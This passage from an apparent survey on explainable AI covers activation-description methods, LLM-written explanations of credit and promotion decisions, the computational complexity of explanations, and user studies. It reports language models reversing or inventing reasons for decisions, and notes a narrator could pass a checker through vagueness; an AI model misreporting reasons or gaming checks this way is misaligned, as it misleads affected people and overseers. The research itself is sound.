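Other groups have found that the descriptions reflect real content in the activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did arithmetic with activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions of the results included the expected word ("queen" in this example) 80 to 87 percent of the time and hardly ever included the subtracted word.

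A description of a model's activations can contain information that the model fails to give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

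Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are available mainly where people need them least. Researchers can confirm a model's account of a calculator or a faulty training example, but they may have nothing to compare with a description that suggests the model has a hidden aim. This seriously limits safety work, but it matters less for an ordinary decision, where someone can change the supposed reason and see whether the result changes.

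### Training for accuracy

Researchers have also tried to reward true descriptions directly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to reconstruct the original text from an activation. The program writes several versions, and training favors those that preserve the meaning, the details, and the names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text. This method improved answers about the main point by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best earlier method, and answers about details by up to 9.3.

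The program also invented patients' names far less often when it reconstructed clinical summaries. But about a third of the texts from its two best-scoring versions consisted largely of repeated phrases. More basically, the program recovers the model's input but does not explain how the model used it.

Bazzani and Mossing kept the natural language autoencoder and added a second language model as a judge, which rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalized claims it could show to be false. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions avoided errors by becoming vague and full of hedges. When they used it only for the last 50 of 550 steps, false claims became much less common and most other abilities did not suffer.

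This kind of training can reward only claims that a judge can check, so it applies to statements about the text. We don't know whether making those statements more accurate also improves statements about the model's reasoning. Longer training on reconstruction alone does not seem to help either. After the first 100 steps, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without written steps.

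Bazzani and Mossing also used a planted hint to test the descriptions. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without that square to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell whether it had from a description of the activation at the square.

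Its accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. If so, even a perfectly accurate description of the activation could not be used to answer the contrastive question of why the model chose this option and not the correct one. That question can be answered by removing the square and running the model again, as in Horacek's sensitivity analysis.

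## Turning extracted reasons into text

A language model's account of its own reasoning is hard to check because there is usually no reliable record to compare it with. For other systems, a program can extract such a record, for example the rules that fired, a minimal conflict or a set of attributions. Turning the record into an explanation means selecting the reasons the reader should learn and putting them into words.

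### Leaving steps unsaid

To word an explanation, a program has to decide the order of the reasons, which ones to merge into one sentence, and which steps to leave out because the reader will infer them. Suppose a rule-based credit check refuses a phone contract. Its full argument might be:

1. Anyone with two unpaid bills is a late payer.
2. You have two unpaid bills.
3. So you are a late payer.
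4. A late payer without a fixed income is a high risk.
5. You have no fixed income.
6. So you are a high risk.
7. The company refuses contracts to high-risk applicants.
8. So the company refuses your application.

A person would probably write, "We refused your application because you have two unpaid bills and no fixed income." This puts the conclusion first, merges lines 2 and 5, and leaves out the rest. Logicians call the full pattern ("if A, then B; A; therefore B") modus ponens. The short form, "A, therefore B", is called modus brevis, and Horacek notes that it usually works better in a text.

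He distinguishes leaving a step unsaid from not selecting it for the explanation. A writer explaining a refusal to a customer leaves out her address because it had nothing to do with the decision. The writer also leaves out the rule about late payers, which did affect the decision, expecting her to work it out.

By 2017, researchers understood fairly well when a program can leave out a single step, such as a definition the reader has mastered, but how to combine several omissions was still largely an open question. In the credit check, each missing line is easy to guess on its own, but with all of them gone, the customer cannot tell whether a fixed income would have been enough to avoid the refusal.

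### Arguments about houses

Before language models, programs made these decisions with explicit rules. Carenini and Moore, in *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments*, describe one that evaluates a house for a particular buyer. It represents the buyer's preferences as a tree of features, with a weight for each feature and a value from 0 to 1 for how much she likes what the house offers. The strength of a feature as evidence is

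weight × (value or 1 − value, whichever is larger)

so a feature can be worth mentioning because the buyer likes it or because she dislikes it. In one example, the neighborhood has a weight of 0.4 and a value of 0.3, and the distance to the park has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.8. Their strengths are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the park is the stronger evidence. The program mentions a feature only if its strength exceeds the average by a chosen margin, which can be negative to let more features in.

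It orders the evidence as textbooks on argumentation recommend. The overall judgment comes first, followed by the strongest point in its favor, and the second strongest comes last to leave a good impression. The strongest counterarguments go in the middle of the other counterarguments, where they have the least effect. This order suits a sales assistant, but a refused applicant looking for an error needs to find the strongest counterarguments easily.

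A separate component then merges sentences, inserts pronouns and linking words such as "even though", and chooses adjectives. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring* (Carenini and Moore, 2001) shows two texts about the same house. One buyer reads about the location first and reads that the quality is "good". The other, who cares more about quality and likes Victorian architecture, reads about the quality first and reads that it is "excellent".

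To test the program, they asked people to choose their four favorite houses from a set, then presented a new house designed to suit them. The score is how much people liked the new house compared with the others on their list, in standard deviations:

| Text about the new house | Score |
|---|---|
| Tailored, about 10 of 19 pieces of evidence | 0.88 |
| Tailored, about 16 of 19 pieces | 0.05 |
| Written for an average buyer | 0.33 |
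| None | 0.25 |

In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Argument Conciseness on Argument Effectiveness*, Carenini and Moore found that the longer text did no better than no text, which supports Horacek's warning about too much detail. But each group had only ten people, and the score measures persuasion, not understanding. In *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments*, Carenini and Moore (2006) also describe the benefit of tailoring as only marginally confirmed.

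Horacek cited this work as evidence that users preferred words to precise graphical displays. But every group also saw the information about the new house as graphics, so the experiments could show only what the text added.

### From a student's question to a paragraph

A language model can do all of this wording without hand-written rules for adjectives or pronouns. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) introduce LLMxMIP, which uses a language model to describe in words the minimal conflicts that their earlier system, X-MILP, showed as graphs.

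One of their examples is a six-semester degree plan, in which odd-numbered semesters are in autumn and even-numbered ones in spring. The software recommends taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it is not in semester 4. The first four steps are the same as in X-MILP, and the last is new:

1. It turns the question into a constraint, *x*(PF,4) = 1, which puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 4.
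2. It adds this to the university's rules, along with a demand that the plan be at least as good as the recommended one. No plan satisfies all of these.
3. It extracts a minimal conflict, which contains the student's request and eight rules. The demand for an equally good plan is not in it, so the request is impossible and not merely a worse choice.
4. It puts each rule into words with a template and links rules that share a variable. This produces the "graph of reasons", which here has 13 links.
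5. It gives a language model the plan, the question, the reasons and the links, and asks for a brief explanation that does not just list the reasons.

The eight rules are:

- Programming Fundamentals can appear in the plan only once.
- It must come before Programming Techniques.
- It must come before Object Oriented Programming.
- One of those two subjects must come before Operating Systems Programming.
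- Operating Systems Programming is compulsory.
- The university does not offer it in spring.
- It does not offer Programming Techniques in autumn.
- It does not offer Object Oriented Programming in autumn.

The model's paragraph covered all eight reasons. When the model received the same reasons without the links, it mentioned only three and added vaguely that "university rules may restrict when certain subjects can be taken".

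Lera-Leri and colleagues compared 65 pairs of texts for each of two problems, degree planning and project scheduling:

| | Degree plans, with graph | Degree plans, without | Projects, with graph | Projects, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Years of education needed | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The graph made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons, because the model mentioned nearly all of them without it. When there were five to ten, the model mentioned about 30 percent more with the graph. The tests used GPT-4o, chosen in March 2025, so newer models may need the graph less.

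The last row estimates the years of education needed to read the text, using a standard formula based on sentence and word length. The estimate of nearly 21 years is more than someone planning a bachelor's degree is likely to have, although long subject names probably inflate it.

According to the paper's abstract, the graph reduces errors, but the tests counted only missing reasons, not false statements. There is good evidence that extracting the conflict prevents one kind of error. When the student asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3, a language model that had only the plan and the data gave a nonexistent prerequisite problem as the reason, although semester 3 would have been just as good. LLMxMIP finds no conflict in such a case and reports this to the student.

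Mentioning every reason is not always best, either. The conflict is minimal as a set of inequalities, but a rule such as "Programming Fundamentals must come before Programming Techniques" stands for several inequalities, only some of which are in the conflict. Once the reader knows the whole rule, the two restrictions on autumn teaching are unnecessary:

1. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and not available in spring, so the student must take it by semester 5.
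2. One of the other two programming subjects has to come before it, by semester 4.
3. Programming Fundamentals has to come before that, by semester 3.

This text is shorter and easier to follow than one with all eight rules. But it also leaves out the rule that Programming Fundamentals can appear only once, so it mentions only five of the eight and would score about 63 percent for completeness. A program could find the two unnecessary restrictions by testing which whole rules, rather than which single inequalities, are necessary for the conflict.

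### How often narrators change the reasons

Researchers have measured errors more closely for attributions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavorable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school. For each decision, the models received the person's data and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

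The texts were checked with a method from *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). A second language model reads only the explanation and extracts the inputs cited there, their values, their order of importance, and whether each counted for or against the person. A program then compares these with the original attributions. In a manual check of 100 texts, the second model had extracted everything correctly from 94.

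| Narrator | Top three inputs mentioned | Direction correct | Order correct | Values correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 99.6% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 94.3% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

The models rarely dropped a reason, but the smaller ones often reversed one. In 86 percent of these reversals, something that had counted in the person's favor became a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. In the promotion data, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favor. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, writing that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

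These errors affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important input to 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men, because more women had one to five years of experience. The error came from the length of experience, so hiding the employees' sex from the model would not solve this.

Some narrators also added reasons, writing to students that poor health had affected the decision, although their instructions stated that the prediction had not used health. In the law school cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race or gender had played no part. It included this statement for 38 percent of non-white applicants but only 12 percent of white ones. The statement was true, but it took up space in a text limited to 250 words, and texts that included it covered fewer other facts about the applicant.

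Some false reasons came from how the content was selected. The school assigned remedial classes to anyone with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of failing. For a third of these students, the top three inputs all pointed toward passing, so the narrator had to explain the assignment using only favorable reasons. Two of the models invented difficulties, even for students who had never failed a class. A better selection would have included the low threshold as a main reason, so that the text could tell students that even a small risk leads to extra classes.

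In a smaller audit, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) also found reversals. They gave a model with 2.7 billion weights the four main factors in a credit decision, and it reversed the direction of three. One case with such a small model can't establish how often these errors happen. But in their data, income raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest, so general knowledge is a poor substitute for the attributions.

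### Checking and correcting the text

The recovered reasons can also guide corrections. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 explanations, the worst of four batches. A program compared each text with the attributions and sent the narrator a list of errors, such as the wrong direction for an input. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after a second.

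More elaborate feedback did not help this model. When another component added instructions for fixing each error, nine faulty texts remained. A component that suggested smoother transitions made the order of the reasons less accurate on four of the five data sets. Readers take this order as a sign of the reasons' importance, so selecting content and wording it are not fully separate.

A narrator could improve its score by being vague, because the program counts an input's value as correct if the text doesn't state it exactly. For example, "many absences" passes whatever the number was. The same language model also wrote the texts and recovered the reasons from them, so it might fail to detect ambiguities in its own texts. He and Martens tried having five different models recover the reasons and vote, which improved the results for four of the five narrators.

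Other projects check different things:

- *NEURON* (2026), on a clinical system, measures how much of the total attribution the text covers, so dropping a minor reason costs little. Its texts covered 94 percent. This doesn't show whether the directions were right.
- *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) splits the text into separate claims and compares each with the data. For claims that are not about numbers, the model that wrote the text also helps to judge it, within fixed rules.
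- *DISSOLVR* (2026), on predicting how well chemicals dissolve, replaces the trained predictor with a random one and gives the narrator the resulting attributions and decision paths. The explanations changed greatly, so the narrator was not just repeating general chemistry. But a narrator that reversed every reason would also pass this test.

The method of recovering reasons could also work for a rule trace, by comparing the rules the text implies with those that fired. It would need to allow for steps the narrator left out on purpose, or it would count "two unpaid bills and no fixed income" as incomplete for not covering all eight lines. A perfect score would show only that the text matches the extracted reasons, so the text would still misrepresent the model if the attributions did.

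### What wording cannot supply

A narrator can shorten an explanation, reorder it, soften its tone and replace technical terms that have familiar equivalents. For example, "Loan_percent_income" becomes "the size of the loan compared with your income". These changes satisfy much of what Horacek's criteria require, as long as the explanation already contains the right content.

Turning an explanation into text cannot supply a justification that the system never had. In the German credit data, a credit history labeled "critical" counted in applicants' favor. A faithful text can tell applicants this, but they will want to know why, and the attribution doesn't include the reason. Instructions to write a coherent story with causes and effects make this problem worse because they call for connections that are not in the narrator's material, such as the one GPT-4o mini tried to provide with its remark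 about stability and commitment.

Wording also cannot create a concept that the system lacks. If a decision depends on an unfamiliar combination of age, income and postal code, a language model might label the combination "financial stability". The label would make the explanation easier to read, but it would be a guess until someone tested whether the combination changes when a person's finances do.

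## How hard explanations are to compute

A program has to find a reason for its result before it can explain it to anyone. This can take a fraction of a second or longer than anyone could wait, depending on the kind of system and the question. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Four classes of problem

- P. The time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If it grows with the square, for example, a problem twice as large takes four times as long.
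- NP. A program can check a proposed answer quickly but may take very long to find one. For the hardest problems in this class, the NP-complete ones, the worst-case time of every known method grows much faster than any fixed power. Suppose the number of combinations doubles with each extra input and a computer tries a billion per second. Then 20 inputs take a millisecond, 40 take 18 minutes and 60 take 36 years. In the related class coNP, a program can quickly check a counterexample.
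- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking a proposed answer can be as hard as an NP-complete problem, so the program faces one slow search inside another.
- #P. The program has to count all the solutions, not just find one. Specialists believe this is harder still.

Nobody has proved that these classes really differ, but nearly all specialists believe it, and the results below assume it.

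### The same questions for three models

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models by how hard it is to answer certain questions about them. They imagine a program that rejects a paper sent to a journal. The author could ask for:

- the smallest change that would alter the result, such as deleting two formulas and adding a better motivation
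- the smallest sufficient reason, such as having more than 10 pages and a font below 11 points
- the number of completions, meaning how many ways of filling in the other inputs lead to acceptance, such as 1 in 20 for papers that cite nothing from the journal

The table gives the results for decision trees, linear classifiers (which compare a weighted sum with a limit) and neural networks with several layers:

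| Question | Tree | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this reason sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Second level |
| Number of completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

To find the smallest change to an input that would alter a decision tree's result, a program works from the ends of the branches to the root, visiting each test only once. In the tree for discussion posts, a long follow-up by an unknown author gets "skip". At the author test, one change (to a known author) leads to "read". At the thread test, one change is still enough. At the root, the post also has to become short, so the answer is two changes.

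To explain a linear classifier's result, an algorithm ranks the inputs by how far each could push the sum toward the other result. Suppose the sum is 7 above the limit, and four inputs could lower it by 5, 3, 2 and 1. Changing the first two is enough to alter the result. If the first stays fixed, the others can lower the sum by only 6, so the first input is by itself a sufficient reason for the result.

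This ranking fails for multilayer networks because the effect of one input depends on the others. To prove that the smallest change is NP-complete for them, Barceló and colleagues start from a problem known to be hard, called vertex cover. One version asks for the fewest guards, standing at the junctions of a building, such that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. The proof turns this into a question about a network:

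1. Give the network one input for each junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose the weights so that the output is 1 only if every corridor has a guard. This is possible because units can compute "and", "or" and "not". For "and", a unit adds up its n inputs, subtracts n − 1 and replaces any negative result with 0.
3. Start with no guards, so the output is 0.
4. Ask for the smallest change that makes the output 1. The answer is the smallest set of guards.

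A program that quickly found the smallest change for every network could therefore also quickly solve the guard problem and, through it, every other problem in NP.

Some hard questions have good approximate answers. A program can efficiently estimate the number of completions to any desired accuracy for a linear classifier, but not for multilayer networks in general. If the weights are limited in certain ways and a further assumption about complexity classes holds, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

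Barceló and colleagues suggest calling a model more interpretable if such questions are easier to answer, though they don't claim that this is the right definition. The definition leaves out whether people can understand the answers. For example, a program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier's decision, but that reason may contain 300 inputs.

### Minimal reasons and smallest reasons

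A minimal reason contains no fact that can be dropped, but it isn't always the shortest reason. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt, and also anyone with both unpaid bills and no fixed income. An applicant with all three problems has two minimal reasons for refusal. One is the bankruptcy alone, and the other is the unpaid bills together with the lack of a fixed income. If a program tries to drop the bankruptcy first, it can, because the other two facts are enough for a refusal. It then can't drop either of those, so it returns the longer reason.

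For a tree, a program can quickly check whether an input can be dropped, so Izza and colleagues could remove redundant conditions from paths in almost no time. But finding the smallest reason is NP-complete, and the program may have to compare very many combinations.

Solvers can often find a short reason for a decision tree's result, even though the problem is hard in general. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, translate the problem into logical clauses. One variable for each input records whether the reason includes it, and one for each node in the tree records whether a case that fits the reason could reach it. The clauses limit the number of inputs in the reason and prevent any case that fits it from reaching the wrong result. The number of clauses stays manageable, and the method worked on trees for recognizing handwritten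 digits.

In constraint systems, too, a minimal conflict is easier to find than the smallest one. QuickXplain finds one minimal conflict with relatively few checks, although each check may be hard. Finding the smallest conflict belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as Gupta and colleagues report for logical formulas. Listing all the minimal conflicts can be infeasible because there are so many. If a customer wants 20 options that cost 100 each and has a fixed budget of 900, every group of ten options is a minimal conflict, and there are 184,756 such groups. With 30 options and a budget of 1,400, there are about 155 million minimal conflicts.

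A minimal reason or conflict is usually a more sensible choice than the smallest one. In tests of X-MILP, finding the smallest conflict took far longer and was rarely worth the extra time.

### Shorter reasons that are sometimes wrong

Another way to shorten a reason is to let it fail in some cases. Arenas and colleagues study reasons that give the right result for at least a share δ of all completions, counting every completion equally.

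One of their trees can represent a lender who approves applicants with a fixed income if they have no other loan or have a guarantor. For an applicant with a fixed income, another loan and a guarantor, the reason "fixed income and a guarantor" guarantees approval. The shorter reason, "fixed income", leads to approval in only three of the four possible combinations of the other two facts, which is good enough if δ is 0.75.

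Lowering δ can shorten the reason, but finding the smallest such reason for a tree remains intractable for every fixed δ. Finding a minimal one is easy for δ = 1 but becomes intractable if the user can choose δ freely.

Another of their examples shows why dropping inputs one at a time no longer works. The result is "yes" unless exactly two of three inputs are true, and in this case all three are true. A reason that includes all three inputs is always right. Dropping any one of them makes the reason right only half the time, so with δ = 5/8 the program would stop and keep all three. But dropping all three gives a reason that is right in 5/8 of cases, because five of the eight possible combinations of inputs lead to "yes".

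That empty reason meets the requirement but explains nothing, so δ should at least be higher than the share of cases that get the result anyway. The hardness results have exceptions. A minimal reason is easy to find if changing an input from false to true can never turn a "yes" into a "no". Both minimal and smallest reasons are easy to find if each part of the tree shares only a few inputs with the rest.

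### When the program has to search and count

A doctor using a Bayesian network may want the most probable combination of values for a few events, such as cancer and a brain tumor, and not for others, such as a headache or a scan result. This is harder to compute than the most probable values of all the events, because for each combination the program has to add up the probabilities over all possible values of the events left out.

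Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, prove that the MAP problem is complete for the class NP^PP. PP contains majority questions, such as whether more than half of all combinations of values satisfy a formula. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) describes NP^PP as the problems that an NP search could solve if it had a "magic sub-routine" to answer such questions in one step.

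The problem stays NP-complete even in networks where at most one route connects any two events. Ordinary probabilities and the most probable explanation of all events are easy to compute in these networks, but even an approximation with a useful guarantee is too hard to compute. Park and Darwiche's approximation methods have no such guarantee, but gave accurate answers in many tests.

Shapley values also require counting, since they average an input's contribution over all subsets of the other inputs. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), programs can compute common versions exactly in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and groups of trees that predict a number. Exact computation is intractable for neural networks and for groups of trees that choose a category, such as random forests, even if the inputs are independent. When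 a model adds up its trees' outputs, a program can calculate the Shapley values for each tree and add those up too, but this doesn't work if the model then turns the total into a yes or no.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact methods generally need to exploit some structure in the model. For networks with two-valued weights, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) identifies layer width as a central obstacle.

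### What solvers manage in practice

All these hardness results concern the worst case. The network in the proof about guards is artificial, and a trained network may be much easier to analyze.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact Shapley values for neural networks without going through every subset of inputs. It groups subsets by which inputs they include and exclude, calculates limits on how much an input can contribute in each group, and splits the groups whose limits are too far apart. It can stop early with a guaranteed range or continue until the limits meet.

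The older program, which goes through every subset of inputs, was faster for up to 20 inputs but ran out of memory beyond that. The new program found exact values for data with 25 inputs in about five minutes. With 60 inputs, it got within 10 percent of the network's output in 13 seconds but did not get within 1 percent in ten minutes.

The number of inputs predicted difficulty poorly. For one handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, the program found the exact values in 34 seconds, because the output was the same for large groups of subsets. Yet it could not find useful limits for three data sets with fewer than 60 inputs. A single run of the usual estimation methods is faster, but it doesn't show how far off the estimate may be.

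Tools guarantee that a reason is sufficient by using verifiers, which prove what a network does over a whole range of inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the second and third inputs are fixed at 1 and the first can be anything from 0 to 1. One unit adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value is between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the network shows that the score for class 1 is between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 is between 46 and 55, so the network chooses class 2 whatever the first input is.

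Their method speeds up verification by merging units that behave similarly and widening the ranges to allow for the error. A reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is then also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too crude to settle a question, the program splits some of the merged units again. The table compares this with two methods that only sample inputs, Anchors and SIS. It shows how often the reasons were truly sufficient and the average time per image:

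| Method | Digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 5 min | 0%, 9 min | 6%, 1.6 min |
| Verifier, full network | 100%, 3.5 min | 100%, 31 min | 100%, 6.5 h |
| Verifier, merged units | 100%, 2 min | 100%, 20 min | 100%, 2.8 h |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the sampling methods, because they are designed to find reasons that only have to hold nearly always. The verified guarantee is also weaker than the one for trees, because it covers only limited changes to the pixels outside the reason, not every value they could take.

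*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports tests on a network with 230,000 nonlinear units and 17 million weights. With a standard definition of a reason, explaining a small photograph took more than seven hours on average, and the reason contained 731 of the 1,024 pixels. The program kept these pixels because it could not prove in time that they were unnecessary, and it had not shown that any of them was needed.

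De Palma and colleagues' alternative sorts the pixels into three groups: those the verifier proved unnecessary, those for which it found a change in the result, and those it could not settle. The sorting took under two hours and put 467 pixels in the second group and 266 in the third. This reflects more accurately what the verifier established, but it still takes far too long to produce an explanation.

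*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gains speed by dropping many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately is not enough, because two pixels may each be unnecessary while the result needs at least one of them. The program therefore calculates a limit on the combined effect of dropping pixels together. It produced guaranteed reasons for a ResNet, a common type of image network, where exact methods become intractable. These reasons may contain unnecessary pixels, but the program can estimate the maximum number.

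These networks are still small. Qwen3-8B, itself a small language model, has almost 500 times as many weights as De Palma and colleagues' largest network.

### Networks designed for quick answers

Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a neural additive model, which has a separate small network for each input and sums their outputs. A program can rank the inputs much as it does for a linear classifier, so it finds the smallest sufficient reason with few calls to the verifier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) adds that each call takes far less computation, because it concerns only one of the small networks.

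The drawback is that inputs cannot interact, which often makes the predictions less accurate. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that if even small groups of inputs can interact, finding the smallest reason is again a second-level problem, as it is for networks in general.

They avoid this by requiring a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. Suppose two parts of a network share an input. When the input is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The sum is 1 either way, so a positive result does not depend on this input. The stronger test lets the program analyze each part separately, but it also allows the input to have a different value in each part. The lowest possible sum is then −2 − 2 = −4, so the program keeps the input in the reason unnecessarily.

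On nine benchmarks, the resulting reasons were still significantly smaller than those from the usual method of dropping one input at a time, and the networks were much more accurate than ordinary additive models.

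## Whether explanations help people

A program may find a correct reason quickly and put it into clear words, and the person who reads it may still be no better off. Experiments that test this measure four different outcomes:

- Liking. People rate how satisfying, clear or helpful they found an explanation.
- Trust. People report how far they trust the system.
- Prediction. People guess what the system will do with new cases, which tests whether they understand how it works.
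- Decisions. People do a task, such as making a diagnosis, and researchers count their correct answers.

### Four outcomes that come apart

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start drawing a US state pension to get the most money over a lifetime. Everyone saw the right answer after each practice case. One group also read a useful explanation, for example that people with long lifespans should wait because their monthly payments will be higher. Another read an empty one, for example that waiting until 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. All three groups then took a test without help:

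| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People with useful explanations did better than people with empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the program. People who were more satisfied with the practice session tended to do better on the test. The ratings came after the test, so people may partly have been rating their own success.

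Explanations that increase trust help people only if the system deserves that trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations increased trust in a recommendation program as much as real ones did.

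To test prediction, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve had a peak or a valley added to it. A colored band, like those that attribution methods produce, marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. For some groups the researchers shifted the band so that it covered only part of the right stretch. After 20 practice curves, people predicted the class of 20 more:

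| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the explanations were nearly useless once 30 percent of the band was in the wrong place. This is direct evidence that faithfulness matters to users, although the comparison between bands that were 100 and 85 percent correct was inconclusive. Even with a perfect band, many people did no better than guessing, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern. People's ratings of the explanations matched their ability to predict only when the band was fully correct, so users with a faulty explanation could not reliably tell how little they had understood.

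*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a test by Hase and Bansal of five methods for explaining a program that classifies texts. None of the methods clearly helped people predict the program's output on new texts.

Being able to predict a system's output does not guarantee better decisions. A doctor, for example, may know what a program will recommend but not when to overrule it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that neither people's ratings of a system nor their ability to predict its output was a good guide to how well they would decide with its help.

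### Michie's criterion

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, proposed a standard based on what people can do after receiving an explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes its three levels. A weak learning program uses data to improve its predictions. A strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong one also teaches this to people, who then perform measurably better than they could by studying the data themselves.

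The effect of an explanation is then

average score after studying the explanation − average score after studying only examples

If the result is negative, the explanation did harm. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves took a similar test, but without a comparison group.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning in 2018. Their program learned a rule about an invented kind of chemistry, and the rule had the same structure as "grandparent" in a family tree. Of 22 students who tried to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 correctly answered an average of 1.8 out of 7 questions about new cases before reading the program's rules, and 5.2 afterwards. A second group, which saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.3.

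The effect is large, but the rules were short and written in Prolog, a programming language the students already knew. The experiment shows that people can apply a rule they could not find themselves, but it does not show that a longer rule would help them.

### When an explanation does harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested rules of different lengths with a disguised version of tic-tac-toe. Players take turns claiming territories, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. A "pair" means two territories in such a set, with the third still free.

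The main comparison covered 58 online volunteers with middling scores at the start. Half of them practiced with explanations of the program's rules and half without:

| Position | Rule the program learned | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a set | None detected |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better scores (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that you can win in two moves after the opponent blocks it | Worse scores (p = 0.005) |

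The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

Ai and colleagues account for these results with a "cognitive window". An explanation harms people when the rule is too complex for them to learn in full, and it does not help when applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, as with a win in one move. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) adds that people who learn only part of a rule end up with incomplete solutions and make more errors.

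To measure complexity, they treat learning as a search through possible rules. The number of possibilities is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of clauses in the rule, m the number of patterns a clause can follow, j the largest number of conditions in a clause, and p the number of basic concepts. In this game m is 4, and j and p are both 2. Judging by how people described their strategies, the researchers estimated that the online volunteers could manage two clauses and a group of students four. This corresponds to 1,024 possibilities for the volunteers and about a million for the students. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion.

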